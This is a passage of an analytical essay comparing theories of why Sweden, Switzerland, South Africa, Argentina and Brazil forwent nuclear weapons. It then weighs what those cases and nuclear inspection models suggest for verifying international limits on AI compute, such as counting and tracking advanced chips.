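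The directors disagreed about how far the rest could be copied. Peixoto thought that parts of the system could work even in the Middle East, though he accepted that this would be hard between countries that trusted each other less. Fernández doubted that it would take hold outside South America. In Argentina and Brazil, she said, engineers came to trust each other first and politicians followed. That is mostly what happened, although the engineers had to wait for generals to settle the dispute over the dam. In the pairs of rivals most often suggested for a second ABACC, engineers have had little chance to meet.

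## Which explanation of nuclear restraint fits all the cases?

No single explanation fits all five states. The level of threat from abroad explains Argentina and Brazil well but Sweden badly. Domestic politics helps explain when governments stopped, but a change of government often doesn't end a weapons programme. Scholars now argue mainly about which causes matter most, and few still claim that one cause decides every case.

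### Sagan's three models

*Why Do States Build Nuclear Weapons?* (Sagan, 1996) sorts the explanations into three models. In the security model, a state builds nuclear weapons when it faces a serious military threat it cannot meet any other way, and gives them up when the threat fades. In the domestic politics model, a bomb serves particular people, such as laboratory directors, air force officers or politicians looking for votes, and the state stops when those people lose influence. In the norms model, leaders choose according to what they think a respectable modern state does.

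Sagan illustrates the norms model with France and Ukraine. In the 1950s, French leaders saw the bomb as the mark of a great power. Ukraine inherited more than 4,000 nuclear weapons when the Soviet Union collapsed, and in 1994 its parliament voted to join the NPT as a non-nuclear state. Sagan argues that the treaty had by then changed what having nuclear weapons meant, and that keeping them would have associated Ukraine with Iraq and North Korea. Western governments also offered money and threatened economic penalties. Sagan thinks the treaty made the threats more believable and the money easier to accept.

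The same event can fit rival models. On the security model, South Africa disarmed because Cuban troops were leaving Angola. Sagan points out that de Klerk asked for a dismantling plan before the Berlin Wall fell, and that officials burned the programme's records before de Klerk disclosed it. Sagan takes this as strong evidence that they feared an ANC government with nuclear weapons. But de Klerk left the uranium to the ANC, which counts against this reading.

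Sagan also criticises scholars for often working backwards from the outcome. If a state built a bomb, they look for the threat that must have caused it, and if it stopped, they look for the threat that must have faded. Leaders' own explanations are not much help, because leaders nearly always say the decision served national security.

One way to test the explanations is to compare states that faced the same threat. Sagan lists eight European countries that could have built a bomb, feared the Soviet Union and had reason to doubt that the United States would protect them. Only France built one. Sweden and Switzerland are the hardest of the other seven to explain with the security model, because they were outside NATO and had no promise of American protection.

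### Willingness and opportunity

Debs and Monteiro (2016), in *Nuclear Politics*, try to rescue the security model by adding what a state's enemies and allies are likely to do. On their theory, a state builds a bomb only if two conditions hold:

willingness: security gained from the bomb > cost of the programme

opportunity: enemy's cost of attacking the programme > enemy's loss if the programme succeeds

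A state gains more security from a bomb if it faces a serious threat, and less if it has strong conventional forces or a reliable ally. Strong forces and allies also make an attack on the programme more damaging for the enemy. A state under serious threat can therefore build a bomb only if it is strong compared with its enemies, or if it has an ally powerful enough to deter an attack but too unreliable to make the bomb unnecessary. According to Debs and Monteiro, no weak state without a protector has ever built one.

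The theory fits Argentina and Brazil well, because a state with no serious enemy has little to gain from a bomb. Admiral Maximiano da Fonseca, Brazil's navy minister from 1979 to 1984, said, "Building an atomic bomb here would be stupid. We have no threats." His navy controlled most of the secret nuclear programme.

In 1973, Argentina decided to buy its second power reactor from Canada and turned down a German offer that included the latest enrichment technology. Monteiro and Debs treat this as a sign that Argentina did not want a bomb. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the Canadian reactor ran on natural uranium, and reactors of that type produce plutonium, which can also be used in a bomb.

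South Africa fits the theory fairly well too. It was stronger than Angola, it felt threatened, and it disarmed after Cuba agreed to withdraw its troops. But it may have decided to build the bomb in 1974, before those troops arrived.

Sweden is harder to fit. Debs and Monteiro discuss it in a chapter on states with "loose allies", alongside China, Israel, India, South Africa, North Korea, Taiwan and Pakistan. All but Sweden and Taiwan built nuclear weapons. The United States forced Taiwan to stop, but there is no record that it threatened to abandon Sweden.

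Sweden was also much weaker than the Soviet Union, so it may have lacked the opportunity. But Swedish leaders worried about becoming a target in a general war, which is different from fearing a strike on their reactors. Debs and Monteiro argue that enemies rarely have to threaten such a strike openly, because governments anticipate the threat and give up their programmes. That may be true, but it makes a government that gave up out of unspoken fear hard to distinguish from one that nobody threatened.

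T. V. Paul's version of the security argument comes closer to what Erlander said. Paul thinks a state may refuse the bomb because having one would make it less safe, for instance by starting an arms race or driving away an ally. Erlander came to believe that nuclear weapons would make Sweden more vulnerable. Debs and Monteiro object that Paul also expects states to build the bomb if they are in dangerous regions and lack firm security guarantees, and Sweden was such a state.

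### When a protector forces a halt

Taiwan and South Korea depended on American protection, and both tried to develop nuclear weapons in the 1970s, when they feared that American troops would leave. Both stopped after Washington warned that continuing would put that protection at risk, even though neither country's enemy had become less dangerous.

Debs and Monteiro explain why such threats work on some allies and fail on others. A weak ally that loses its protector is exposed to attack before its bomb is ready, so it has to give in. A strong ally can finish the programme alone, and the United States can stop it only by offering more protection. Israel, for example, continued its programme despite American threats.

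In *Alliance Coercion and Nuclear Restraint*, Gerzhoy finds the same method in American dealings with West Germany between 1954 and 1969. He argues that promises of protection are not enough, because no government can be sure they will last. The protector must also threaten to withdraw its protection, while assuring its ally that the protection will continue if the ally gives up the bomb. In *Article Review 50*, a review of Gerzhoy's work, Miller (2016) repeats Gerzhoy's count that 12 of 27 states under American protection explored or pursued nuclear weapons during the Cold War.

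Miller uses West Germany as a counterexample to Debs and Monteiro's claim that a reliable ally removes a state's wish for a bomb. West Germany had a treaty guarantee, hundreds of thousands of American troops and access to American nuclear weapons on its soil, but it still wanted a bomb. Debs and Monteiro could answer that the Germans doubted the guarantee. They would then need a way to judge whether a guarantee is reliable before knowing what the protected state did.

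Miller also asks why an ally would start a programme if it could expect punishment. He suggests that the United States had no credible reputation for enforcing its policy until the 1970s. After that, governments may have expected penalties and never begun. If so, a list of the states Washington punished would make its threats look less effective than they were, because it would include mostly states that had defied them.

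None of the five states depended on the United States as Taiwan did. Sweden came closest, since it wanted American missiles, but the United States won it over with cheap reactor fuel. South Africa lost its American fuel and built the bomb anyway. Argentina and Brazil enriched uranium in secret in the late 1970s and 1980s, partly because of American restrictions, even though by Miller's account the threat of punishment had become credible by then. American coercion seems to work best on governments that could not survive without American help.

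### Coalitions, leaders and norms

Etel Solingen explains restraint by how a country's rulers hope to stay in power. Leaders who rely on exporters, banks and foreign investors avoid the bomb because it would bring isolation. Leaders who favour self-sufficiency have less to lose from isolation and often find the bomb attractive. She allows exceptions where an inward-looking neighbour is seeking nuclear weapons, or where the country already had them before it opened its economy.

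Sagan follows Solingen on Argentina and Brazil. He argues that neither country's enemies became less threatening in the 1980s, and that Argentina's defeat by a nuclear power in the Falklands should, if anything, have made a bomb more attractive. He attributes their restraint to new governments that wanted access to world markets. Monteiro and Debs would reply that the two countries never built a bomb because they had no serious enemy, and that there was no weapons drive to reverse.

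South Korea is a difficult case for Solingen's theory. By her own account, President Park Chung-hee began to turn the country towards world markets in 1964, yet his government sought nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Her first exception does not obviously explain this, because the programme began long before North Korea had a bomb. A supporter could argue that South Korea gave in to American pressure because it depended on exports. Solingen's theory would then explain why the pressure worked, rather than offer an alternative to pressure as the explanation.

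Jacques Hymans looks at how individual leaders see their country. He argues that the leaders most likely to want a bomb see their nation as opposed to a foreign enemy and as its equal or better, and so feel both fear and pride. Ornstein, the Argentine official who compared nuclear competition with Brazil to sport, described pride without much fear. That would fit a government that raced for the technology but never ordered a weapon.

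Another line of research looks at leaders' earlier lives. Arms Control Wonk's *Rebel With A Bomb* (2015) reports that Matthew Fuhrmann and Michael Horowitz found that leaders who were once rebels are more likely to want nuclear weapons. Nelson Mandela, who had helped found an armed movement, is an exception. He inherited South Africa's weapons uranium in 1994 and did not rebuild the bomb.

Maria Rublee attributes nuclear restraint mainly to norms that spread with the NPT. Debs and Monteiro object that six of today's nine nuclear states had the bomb before the treaty took effect in 1970, when the norm barely existed, and that South Africa, India, Pakistan and North Korea built theirs afterwards. They also suspect that some of what Rublee calls persuasion was coercion by the great powers.

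### How the explanations fare

In the table, a hit means the cause was present and the government's conduct or papers point to it. A miss means the evidence contradicts the explanation. The remaining results are unclear.

| Explanation of restraint | Sweden | Switzerland | South Africa | Argentina | Brazil |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little threat, or a reliable ally | Unclear | Unclear | Hit | Hit | Hit |
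| American pressure | Unclear | Miss | Unclear | Miss | Miss |
| Rulers who wanted open trade | Unclear | Unclear | Hit | Hit | Hit |
| Leaders' idea of the nation | Miss | Unclear | Unclear | Hit | Unclear |
| Norms against the bomb | Unclear | Miss | Unclear | Miss | Miss |

American pressure does not explain Switzerland's restraint, because the Federal Council had refused to pay for a weapon five years before the superpowers pressed it to sign the NPT. In Argentina and Brazil, American pressure led both governments to build plants that made a bomb easier to produce.

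Norms don't explain why Argentina and Brazil held back. Both governments rejected the Non-Proliferation Treaty as unfair and defended a right to nuclear explosions until 1990, yet neither built a weapon in that time. The Swiss government cut off its programme's funding before it signed the treaty. A norm may have helped in Sweden, where Undén's disarmament campaign at the United Nations made a national bomb embarrassing, but the Swedish programme had effectively ended by 1966, before there was a treaty to sign.

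Hymans's explanation does not fit Sweden, because the same prime minister, Tage Erlander, first favoured the bomb and later opposed it. His view of Sweden and its likely enemy does not seem to have changed much in between, but he changed his mind about whether a bomb would help.

South Africa fits the open-trade explanation better than Solingen's theory requires. Her second exception covers countries that built the bomb before opening their economies, so her theory would still have held if de Klerk had kept the weapons. He gave them up, and one of his stated reasons was to end the country's isolation.

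Sweden and Switzerland both depended on foreign trade throughout, including the years when their officers wanted nuclear weapons, so trade cannot easily explain why support for the bomb rose and fell. Trade did matter in one way, because cheap imported fuel undid the Swedish military's plan.

Sagan's broad domestic politics model is not in the table because it would fit nearly every case. A party split, a procurement scandal or a new president preceded each decision to stop. Sagan admits that nobody has a good theory of when a coalition for or against the bomb will win, and without one the model can fit almost any result.

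The table also leaves out delay. Hymans has a separate theory that badly managed programmes take longer, and Debs and Monteiro accept that delay gives the world time to become safer. In Sweden, delays in building reactors gave opponents time to campaign and gave the United States time to cut the price of its fuel.

### Two rivals that went ahead

Like Argentina and Brazil, India and Pakistan were neighbours with civilian nuclear industries, but they built nuclear weapons. The security model offers a simple chain of causes. India fought China in 1962, China tested a bomb in 1964, India exploded a nuclear device in 1974, and Pakistan followed India.

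Sagan doubts the Indian part of this story because of the ten-year gap. American intelligence estimated in 1963 that India could test a weapon in four or five years, but India started no crash programme after the Chinese test. Prime Minister Lal Bahadur Shastri opposed a bomb, partly because of its estimated cost of $42 million to $84 million. Homi Bhabha, the head of India's atomic energy commission, claimed that 50 bombs would cost less than $21 million, but his figure left out the reactors. Shastri agreed to secret work that would let India explode a device within six months of a decision. Bhabha's successor, Vikram Sarabhai, then stopped that work.

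After Sarabhai died in 1971, scientists persuaded Prime Minister Indira Gandhi to approve a nuclear test. Her defence minister learned of the final decision ten days before the explosion, and her foreign minister two days before. The armed forces had no chance to say how they would use a bomb. Gandhi's popularity was at a record low before the test and rose by a third in the month after it. This makes a carefully planned response to China look unlikely, though Sagan concedes that it doesn't prove she acted for votes.

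The security model does better with Pakistan, which had lost a war to a stronger India in 1971. In 1974 Prime Minister Zulfikar Ali Bhutto said that with enough conventional arms his country would not "hazard our economic future" on a nuclear programme. He had already started one, so he may have been bargaining for those arms. But Debs and Monteiro would expect a weak state to make that offer, because conventional arms reduce what it gains from a bomb.

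Pakistan had lost half its population to Bangladesh in the 1971 war, whereas Argentina and Brazil had not fought each other since 1828. That contrast favours the threat explanation. But India and Pakistan also had inward-looking economies when they began their programmes, as Solingen would expect. India still tested weapons in 1998, after it began to open its economy in 1991, though Solingen's exceptions for hostile neighbours and existing weapons cover this case. Comparing the two pairs therefore does not show whether threat or trade better explains restraint.

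### What the statistical studies found

Statistical studies try to separate the causes by comparing many more countries. They treat each country in each year as one observation, and estimate how its wealth, enemies, allies or trade change the chance that it will start or complete a weapons programme.

In an influential 2004 study, Sonali Singh and Christopher Way found that states with rivals and frequent military disputes were more likely to seek nuclear weapons, while states with a great-power ally or close ties to the world economy were less likely to. In 2007 Dong-Joon Jo and Erik Gartzke found that threats and technical capacity both made a programme more likely, and that NPT members were less likely to start one. In 2010 Harald Müller and Andreas Schmidt studied states that had stopped their programmes and gave much of the credit to the treaty and its norm against proliferation.

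CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* explains why data on treaty membership can't directly show the treaty's effect. A country may join because it has already decided against the bomb, so its restraint is not necessarily an effect of joining. Argentina joined in 1995, more than four years after it accepted inspections, and South Africa joined after dismantling its bombs. In a dataset, both would look like members that obeyed the treaty.

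Secrecy also makes the dates uncertain, and there are so few programmes that a change to one can alter the results. Historians date the end of Sweden's programme anywhere from 1966 to 1972. Monteiro and Debs list an Argentine programme from 1968 to 1990 because Argentina opened a pilot reprocessing plant in 1968 while opposing the treaties. Yet they conclude that Argentina was not seeking a bomb. Alexander Montgomery and Sagan warned about such uncertain dates and crude measures in 2009.

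In 2016, Mark Bell retested 31 variables that earlier studies had linked to nuclear weapons programmes. He checked whether each variable's apparent effect remained when he included different combinations of other variables in the calculation. He then estimated the effects from some of the cases and used those estimates to predict the rest. He also used "random forests", which split the data repeatedly to look for more complicated patterns. Few of the variables explained much, and even fewer improved on the predictions of a very simple model.

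Chance alone could produce several of the original findings. If researchers test 31 irrelevant variables that are unrelated to each other, with a 5 per cent risk of a false result for each, there is about an 80 per cent chance that at least one will look important. Bell also complains that there are more explanations than cases. Debs and Monteiro count more than two dozen states that have had a nuclear programme with a military side, which is a small number for testing so many variables.

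Solingen and Malnight (2023), in *More Noise Than Signal in Proliferation Studies*, accept most of Bell's criticism but dispute what it means for Solingen's theory. Statistical studies usually measure openness by how much a country trades. Park's South Korea traded very little in 1964, although he had already chosen to build his rule on exports, so the usual measure would have put his government in the wrong group. Solingen and Malnight also point out that Bell's 31 variables did not include the strength of coalitions. Bell himself accepts that a weak correlation does not prove that a factor had no effect.

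Solingen and Malnight prefer detailed comparisons between countries, which they say show a strong link since the 1970s between giving up nuclear weapons and joining the world economy. Such comparisons address the problem of crude measurement, but they depend on scholars judging which coalition was in charge, often when they already know what the country did. Solingen and Malnight did judge one case in advance, saying that the fate of Iran's programme would depend heavily on the struggle between supporters and opponents of economic opening. The United States left the nuclear agreement with Iran in 2018 and bombed Iranian nuclear sites in 2025, so nobody can say whether opening the economy would have been enough.

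The causes may also have changed over time. Kaplow (2024), in *The Changing Face of Nuclear Proliferation*, tests this by estimating his models on a moving window of years instead of the whole nuclear age at once. He gives good reasons to suspect a change: nuclear technology has become easier to get, and the NPT did not exist when the first programmes began. Sweden's decision in the 1960s may therefore be a poor guide to Brazil's in 1990.

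### What can five cases separate?

The five cases are enough to show that some conditions are not necessary for restraint. Argentina and Brazil did not build nuclear weapons while they were outside the NPT, so restraint does not require the treaty. Sweden and Switzerland did not build them even though no ally had promised to defend them, so restraint does not require a defence guarantee either.

Argentina and Brazil also help to separate the decision not to build a bomb from the decision to accept inspection. They had little to fear from each other by 1979 but did not agree to mutual inspection until 1990, so low threat alone was not enough to produce an agreement. One such pair is too few to show whether trade, elections or the two presidents made the difference.

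South Africa's case cannot show whether external threat or domestic politics better explains nuclear restraint, because peace in Angola, the start of F. W. de Klerk's presidency and political reform all came within fourteen months. *Examining Contending Explanatory Models of Nuclear Proliferation* argues that security is more fundamental than the other causes because it influences both domestic politics and norms. That is plausible here, since peace in Angola made political reform less risky for de Klerk. But his plans for reform also changed what he stood to gain from disarming.

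Choosing only states that ended up without nuclear weapons creates a further problem, because anything they have in common may also be true of states that built them. Until 1971, India's history looked much like Sweden's. In both countries, politicians disagreed about the bomb, scientists gave low estimates of the cost, and the government compromised by paying for preparations without ordering a weapon. India went on to explode a nuclear device in 1974.

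## Do these cases show that rivals can forgo a decisive technology?

These cases show that states can forgo a powerful weapon they could have built, even when no treaty prohibits it. They are much weaker evidence that a state would forgo a weapon it expected to settle a contest with a rival, because none of the five states clearly faced that choice when it ended its programme.

### What the forecasters expected

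In March 1960 Denis Healey, later Britain's defence minister, claimed that no country with the physical means to build a bomb had yet "resisted the temptation". *Predicting Proliferation* (Yusuf 2009), a survey of forecasts since 1945, quotes him as typical of the time. Most studies written before 1964, both secret and academic, treated the spread of the bomb as inevitable.

Healey was probably wrong even then. Two British writers, Leonard Beaton and John Maddox, estimated in 1962 that Canada had been able to build a bomb since 1957, but Canada had not built one. His rule also rested on only four countries: the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France.

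Later forecasters named the states they had in mind, so their lists can be compared with what happened.

| Year | Forecast | States on the list that built a bomb |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | The National Planning Association, an American research body: 12 states could make a few weapons within five years | 3 (France, China, India) |
| 1963 | Robert McNamara, the American defence secretary: 8 new nuclear states might emerge within ten years | 4 (China, Israel, India, South Africa), but only the first two in time |
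| 1966 | Beaton: 8 more states might build the bomb between 1975 and 1985 | 2 (Pakistan, South Africa) |
| 1975 | The CIA: 10 more states had the potential and the incentive | 2 (Pakistan, South Africa) |

Sweden, Switzerland, South Africa, Argentina and Brazil each appear on at least one of these lists. The 1960 study put Sweden and Switzerland in its top group, and South Africa, Argentina and Brazil in its bottom group, for countries that had the technical capacity to build the bomb but could not afford it. Of the five, only South Africa built it. Yusuf blames such errors on forecasters who focused on whether a country could build the bomb and neglected whether it wanted to.

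President Kennedy warned in March 1963 that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s. By the end of that decade, eight states had built or exploded a nuclear device.

Optimists made mistakes too. In 1962 Beaton and Maddox pointed to India, Sweden, Israel and Canada as capable states that had chosen not to build the bomb, and expected them to keep to that choice. India and Israel later built it. After China's first test in 1964, Beaton changed his mind and forecast as many as 32 nuclear states by 1995, which Yusuf considers perhaps the gloomiest forecast of the Cold War.

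The gloomy forecasts of nuclear proliferation may also have helped to prevent it. *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2022) calls the fear that civilian reactors would spread the bomb a partly "self-defeating prophecy", because it led governments to adopt policies that made weapons programmes easier to detect and punish. If so, the small number of nuclear states does not show what would have happened without that fear.

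### How many tried, and how many succeeded?

Most states that considered the bomb turned it down. In Bleek's count, ten of the thirty-one acquired it. But most states that launched a weapons programme succeeded. The same ten make up 59 per cent of the seventeen that did so, or 63 per cent if there were sixteen, the number Bleek's other publisher gives.

The success rate depends on what counts as pursuing a bomb. A strict definition leaves out states that hedged and stopped, so most of the states that remain are ones that built one. For example, a historian who thinks Argentina and Brazil were only hedging would remove them from a hypothetical list of seventeen programmes, and the success rate would rise from 59 to 67 per cent.

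Healey's claim was about states able to build a bomb, which is yet another group. Robichaud, in Asterisk, says two dozen countries keep some ability to build one as a hedge, while nine have the bomb. On those figures, about a quarter of capable states are armed. That refutes Healey's rule, but it doesn't show how strongly the others were tempted.

The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) judges that efforts to prevent the spread of nuclear weapons have been relatively successful, but it examines South Korea, Saudi Arabia and Turkey as countries that might still build them.

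### From the bomb to other technologies

Some people who worry about AI draw a general lesson from such cases. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) argues that valuable technologies are not inevitable and that societies often hold them back out of caution. For example, few countries pursue human cloning or genetic enhancement, even though it might make them more competitive. American regulators banned human trials of strep A vaccines from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the infection killed 500,000 people a year worldwide.

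Grace's list also includes nuclear, biological and perhaps chemical weapons, with the caveat "or maybe these just aren't useful". If they aren't useful, giving them up is little evidence that states would forgo a technology that is useful.

AI Impacts, the research group that published her essay, has been collecting cases of this kind. Its page *Incentivized technologies not pursued* contains three finished studies, on geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate to limit warming), nuclear power, and vaccine trials that infect volunteers on purpose. Nuclear weapons appear only in a list of plausible cases that the group had not investigated when it last updated the page, in October 2023.

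The three finished studies are also a poor guide to how rivals behave. A country that rejects nuclear power may pay more for electricity, but it does not give its neighbour a new way to threaten it. In AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, the main doubt about these cases is who could have captured the benefits, so the temptation might have been closer to $10 billion than to $1 trillion. A state that built the bomb would clearly have received any benefit from it, but that benefit may not have been large.

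AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* mainly looks for people who gave up something valuable because of harm that would not directly affect them. Sweden is a poor example, since Erlander worried that a bomb would attract an attack on Sweden. Self-interest may be a more dependable reason for restraint than concern for others, but it works only while the technology looks bad for its owner.

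Grace also questions whether rivals are always in a race. In her simplest game, a player uses up 1 unit to build a weapon, and a player who builds alone takes 10 units from the other. Each player does better by building, whether or not the other does, so both build and end up worse off than if neither had.

She then supposes that if anyone builds, there is a 50 per cent chance of a disaster that costs each player 10. The average results for one player are now:

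| | The other holds back | The other builds |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 0 | −10 |
| Build | −1 | −6 |

Each player should now copy the other, so two players who trust each other can both hold back. With Grace's other numbers unchanged, this holds when the chance of disaster is between 45 and 90 per cent. Below 45 per cent both should build, and above 90 per cent neither should. Grace says her numbers are made up. The games show that competition alone does not make a race unavoidable, but they cannot show which game real rivals are playing.

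In these games, the players hold back because the technology itself is dangerous, whereas Argentina and Brazil had reason to hold back because neither had much to win from the other.

### Was the bomb decisive for these states?

A technology is decisive between two rivals if it would let one of them defeat or coerce the other. The bomb would have given Sweden or Switzerland little such power, because their likely attacker already had a far larger arsenal. South Africa meant to use its weapons to get the United States to intervene on its behalf. Argentina and Brazil come closest to being rivals that gave up a decisive technology, because neither had the bomb and either could have built it first. But after they settled their quarrel over the Itaipu dam in 1979, they had no dispute serious enough to justify a nuclear threat.

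Many Swedish and Swiss commanders thought otherwise at the time. Their governments held back anyway, so restraint did not require everyone to agree that the weapon was useless. But Erlander held back partly because he had stopped believing his commanders, and nobody knows what he would have done if he had still believed them.

### Latecomers, protectors and leaders

When the five states made their choices, other states also already had the bomb and wanted to keep it from spreading. The United States and the Soviet Union began serious negotiations on a non-proliferation treaty in 1965. According to Robichaud, the Soviet Union suppressed nuclear ambitions among its own allies, and after India's 1974 test the main exporters of nuclear technology tightened their controls. Two rivals who lead the development of a technology have no stronger power to restrain them in this way.

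This outside pressure does not explain everything, since Switzerland's government had already refused to pay for a bomb when the superpowers began to pressure it. But nobody knows how Argentina and Brazil would have behaved if no great power had objected to a bomb in South America.

Some states could also rely on another country's nuclear weapons. Bleek's thirty-one include countries such as West Germany and South Korea, which gave up a bomb of their own but still benefited from the technology because American weapons protected them. This matters more for the overall count than for the five states. Sweden and Switzerland had no promise of protection, and South Africa expected no help.

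The leading nuclear powers never gave up the bomb. After the Second World War, the United States proposed international control of atomic energy, but according to Robichaud, neither President Truman nor Stalin saw the bomb mainly as a common threat. The Soviet foreign minister Andrei Gromyko later wrote that he was certain Stalin would not have given up building his own bomb. The two countries still had 57,000 nuclear weapons when the Cold War ended.

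South Africa dismantled its arsenal, but only after the threat that had led it to build the weapons had faded. The superpowers abolished one class of missile in 1987, but each kept other weapons that could destroy its rival. So there is no good nuclear example of two leading rivals giving up the technology they most feared in each other's hands.

### How likely must detection be?

A simple model shows why it matters how much a state could gain by cheating. Suppose two rivals agree not to build a weapon. A state that keeps the agreement receives C. If it cheats and nobody notices, it receives T, and if inspectors catch it, it receives P. When the chance of being caught is p, cheating is worth on average:

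p × P + (1 − p) × T

Keeping the agreement is better when C is larger than this, which happens when:

p > (T − C) / (T − P)

The numbers below are illustrative and do not measure any real country's interests.

| | C | T | P | Chance of detection needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest prize | 3 | 5 | 1 | more than 50% |
| Large prize | 3 | 20 | 1 | more than about 89% |
| Large prize, severe penalty | 3 | 20 | −10 | more than about 57% |
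| Large prize, late penalty | 3 | 20 | 3 | no chance is high enough |

A larger prize requires much better inspection, although a severe penalty can make up for some of the difference. In the last row, a cheating state has gained so much by the time inspectors find out that being caught is no worse than having kept the agreement, so even certain detection would not deter it. With a decisive technology, inspectors therefore have to discover cheating while the other side can still respond.

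The same comparison applies to the uranium plants that ABACC inspects. At the largest hypothetical plant described earlier, accounting alone had about a 60 per cent chance of revealing the loss of one significant quantity. That would deter cheating for a small gain but not for a large one. Argentina and Brazil had little to gain from cheating each other, so their agreement did not need perfect inspection, and it tells us less about rivals who would gain a great deal.

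The model treats a government as a single decision-maker, although Brazil's air force drilled test shafts while the navy argued against a bomb. It leaves out false alarms, which can lead a state to punish an honest partner. It covers only one decision by one state, whereas real rivals watch each other for years, and each may cheat because it expects the other to. It also assumes that inspection has no drawbacks for the inspected state.

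### When inspection itself is dangerous

Governments often refuse inspection because of what else the inspectors would see. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, build their theory on this problem. Inspectors must see enough to catch cheating, but if they see too much, the other side may learn how to attack or how to win an arms race. An agreement that relies on inspection is possible only if:

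least openness that deters cheating ≤ most openness that is safe to allow

In Coe and Vaynman's model, rivals could always reach an agreement if opening up carried no military risk, however great the temptation to cheat. They could make inspection as thorough as necessary, and both would save the cost of arming. This result depends on inspectors being able to see everything that matters. Coe and Vaynman show in an appendix that their main results also hold when both sides can arm, as Argentina and Brazil could.

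Coe and Vaynman use Iraq as an example of the two requirements conflicting. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors needed to enter Saddam Hussein's palaces, which were large enough to hide weapons work. But he lived in them, and the United States was trying to have him overthrown. American intelligence officers had joined earlier inspection teams. Coe and Vaynman argue that he obstructed the inspectors to protect himself rather than to hide weapons, and that Washington took this as a sign of guilt. Iraq had in fact suspended its programmes by 1996.

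Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which spies could count in the shipyards. They could not agree to limit aircraft or armies, because civilian factories and conscripts could quickly be turned to war and only inspectors could have checked them. Britain feared that inspectors would discover how few military supplies it had. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes a related dilemma that applies to almost all technology, including AI. States may want to limit its military uses without losing the civilian ones.

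Better inspection methods can make an agreement possible. In the early 1980s the United States proposed letting inspectors go anywhere at any time to check a ban on intermediate-range missiles, but then decided that it could not accept such inspections itself. The 1987 treaty gave inspectors much less access. For one Soviet missile factory, American negotiators devised a sensor that could detect whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of the permitted ones.

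### Why Argentina and Brazil could open their plants

Coe and Vaynman's argument fits Argentina and Brazil well, although they do not use the two countries as a case. Nuclear material is comparatively easy to inspect because the plants that make it are large, few and slow. ABACC does not attempt the harder task of detecting weapons design.

Opening the plants also carried little military risk. The two armed forces had shifted their focus to threats from outside the continent, so the layout of a Brazilian enrichment plant was of little use for a war, and its secrets were mostly industrial. Submarine fuel, which did involve a military secret, got special procedures instead of normal inspection.

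Coe and Vaynman suggest that a third party can ease the problem by inspecting a state and reporting only whether it has kept the agreement. ABACC does this only in part, because its inspectors come from Argentina and Brazil and see each other's plants. Each government had to accept that its neighbour's engineers would learn something. That was tolerable for two countries that no longer expected to fight each other, but rivals who do expect to fight need inspection more and also risk more by allowing it.

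The risk that inspections will give a rival useful information can change. When Brazil refused mutual inspections in 1977, it and Argentina still had plans for a war against each other, so an inspector might have learned something useful. Vaynman's later book, *Enemies in Agreement* (2026), as summarised by the New Books Network, argues that uncertainty from new leaders or social unrest can make arms control between adversaries possible. Collor and Menem fit that pattern, since Collor had been in office for eight months and Menem for sixteen when they promised to let inspectors in.

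## What could rivals inspect if the technology were AI?

Nuclear inspectors track uranium and plutonium because nobody can build a bomb without one or the other. Inspectors of AI would need to track something just as essential. A modern AI system, or "model", is a computer file containing billions of numbers called weights. Developers train it by using specialised chips to run an algorithm over a huge body of data, adjusting the weights until the model performs well. Training therefore requires data, algorithms and compute (the amount of processing, counted in arithmetic operations).

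Most proposals for checking AI agreements begin with chips, because chips are physical objects that need buildings and a great deal of electricity, while data and algorithms are easy to copy and send abroad. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, a report from Oxford University, judge compute easier to control than data or algorithms. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, adds that governments can refuse to sell chips to a buyer and can set numerical limits on training runs.

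### The nuclear system, part by part

*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) looked for AI counterparts to 24 of the IAEA's tools. The table makes a broader comparison, covering the main parts of nuclear inspection.

| Nuclear inspection | AI counterpart | What carries over | What breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fissile material | Advanced chips | Only a few firms can make them | The same chip does harmless and dangerous work |
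| List of nuclear facilities | Register of data centres | Large sites are visible from space | Small sites look like ordinary buildings |
| Opening inventory | Count of chips | Inspectors can compare a declaration with what they find | Makers have already sold millions, some to unknown owners |
| Significant quantity | Compute threshold | One number tells inspectors how much matters | The number falls as algorithms improve |
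| Seals and cameras | Tamper-evident cases, power and network sensors | They show whether anyone has moved or opened a machine | A sealed chip can still run forbidden work |
| Managed access | Tests that hide the weights and code | Inspectors get an answer without seeing the secret | The secret is also the evidence |

### Counting chips

In one respect, chips are easier to account for than uranium, because they are separate items that inspectors can count exactly. A useful inventory would also record each chip's speed, much as a uranium inventory records the uranium-235 content.

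New chips are also relatively easy to track. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, note that one Dutch company, ASML, makes all the machines that print the most advanced chips, and that TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all of these chips. Only three firms make the fast memory used with them. If inspectors lost track of new production, governments could shut down the factories. Ansari warns that this concentration may not last.

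Inspectors would find it hard to check that a count of the AI chips already in use was complete, the same problem they faced in South Africa. Koopmanschap and Barten cite figures from the research group Epoch AI, which traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. It attributed another 1.1 million to China as a whole. The remaining 3.4 million belong to smaller companies or unknown owners. Epoch identified the buildings that house only 15 per cent of all the chips, but it looked only for large sites and used public sources. Governments with spies, customs records and the power to demand declarations could do better.

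Inspectors in South Africa depended mostly on South African records. AI inspectors could compare a country's declaration of imported chips with the manufacturers' sales records, many of which are held abroad. This would not work for chips the country had made itself or smuggled in.

Krawec proposes that developers file confidential lists of all the hardware in each data centre, modelled on the lists of nuclear material that the IAEA receives. She rates its present feasibility as low because no international body has the power to demand such lists. The locations of military data centres would be especially sensitive, but Baker (2023) points out in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* that Washington and Moscow told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

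### A threshold that keeps shrinking

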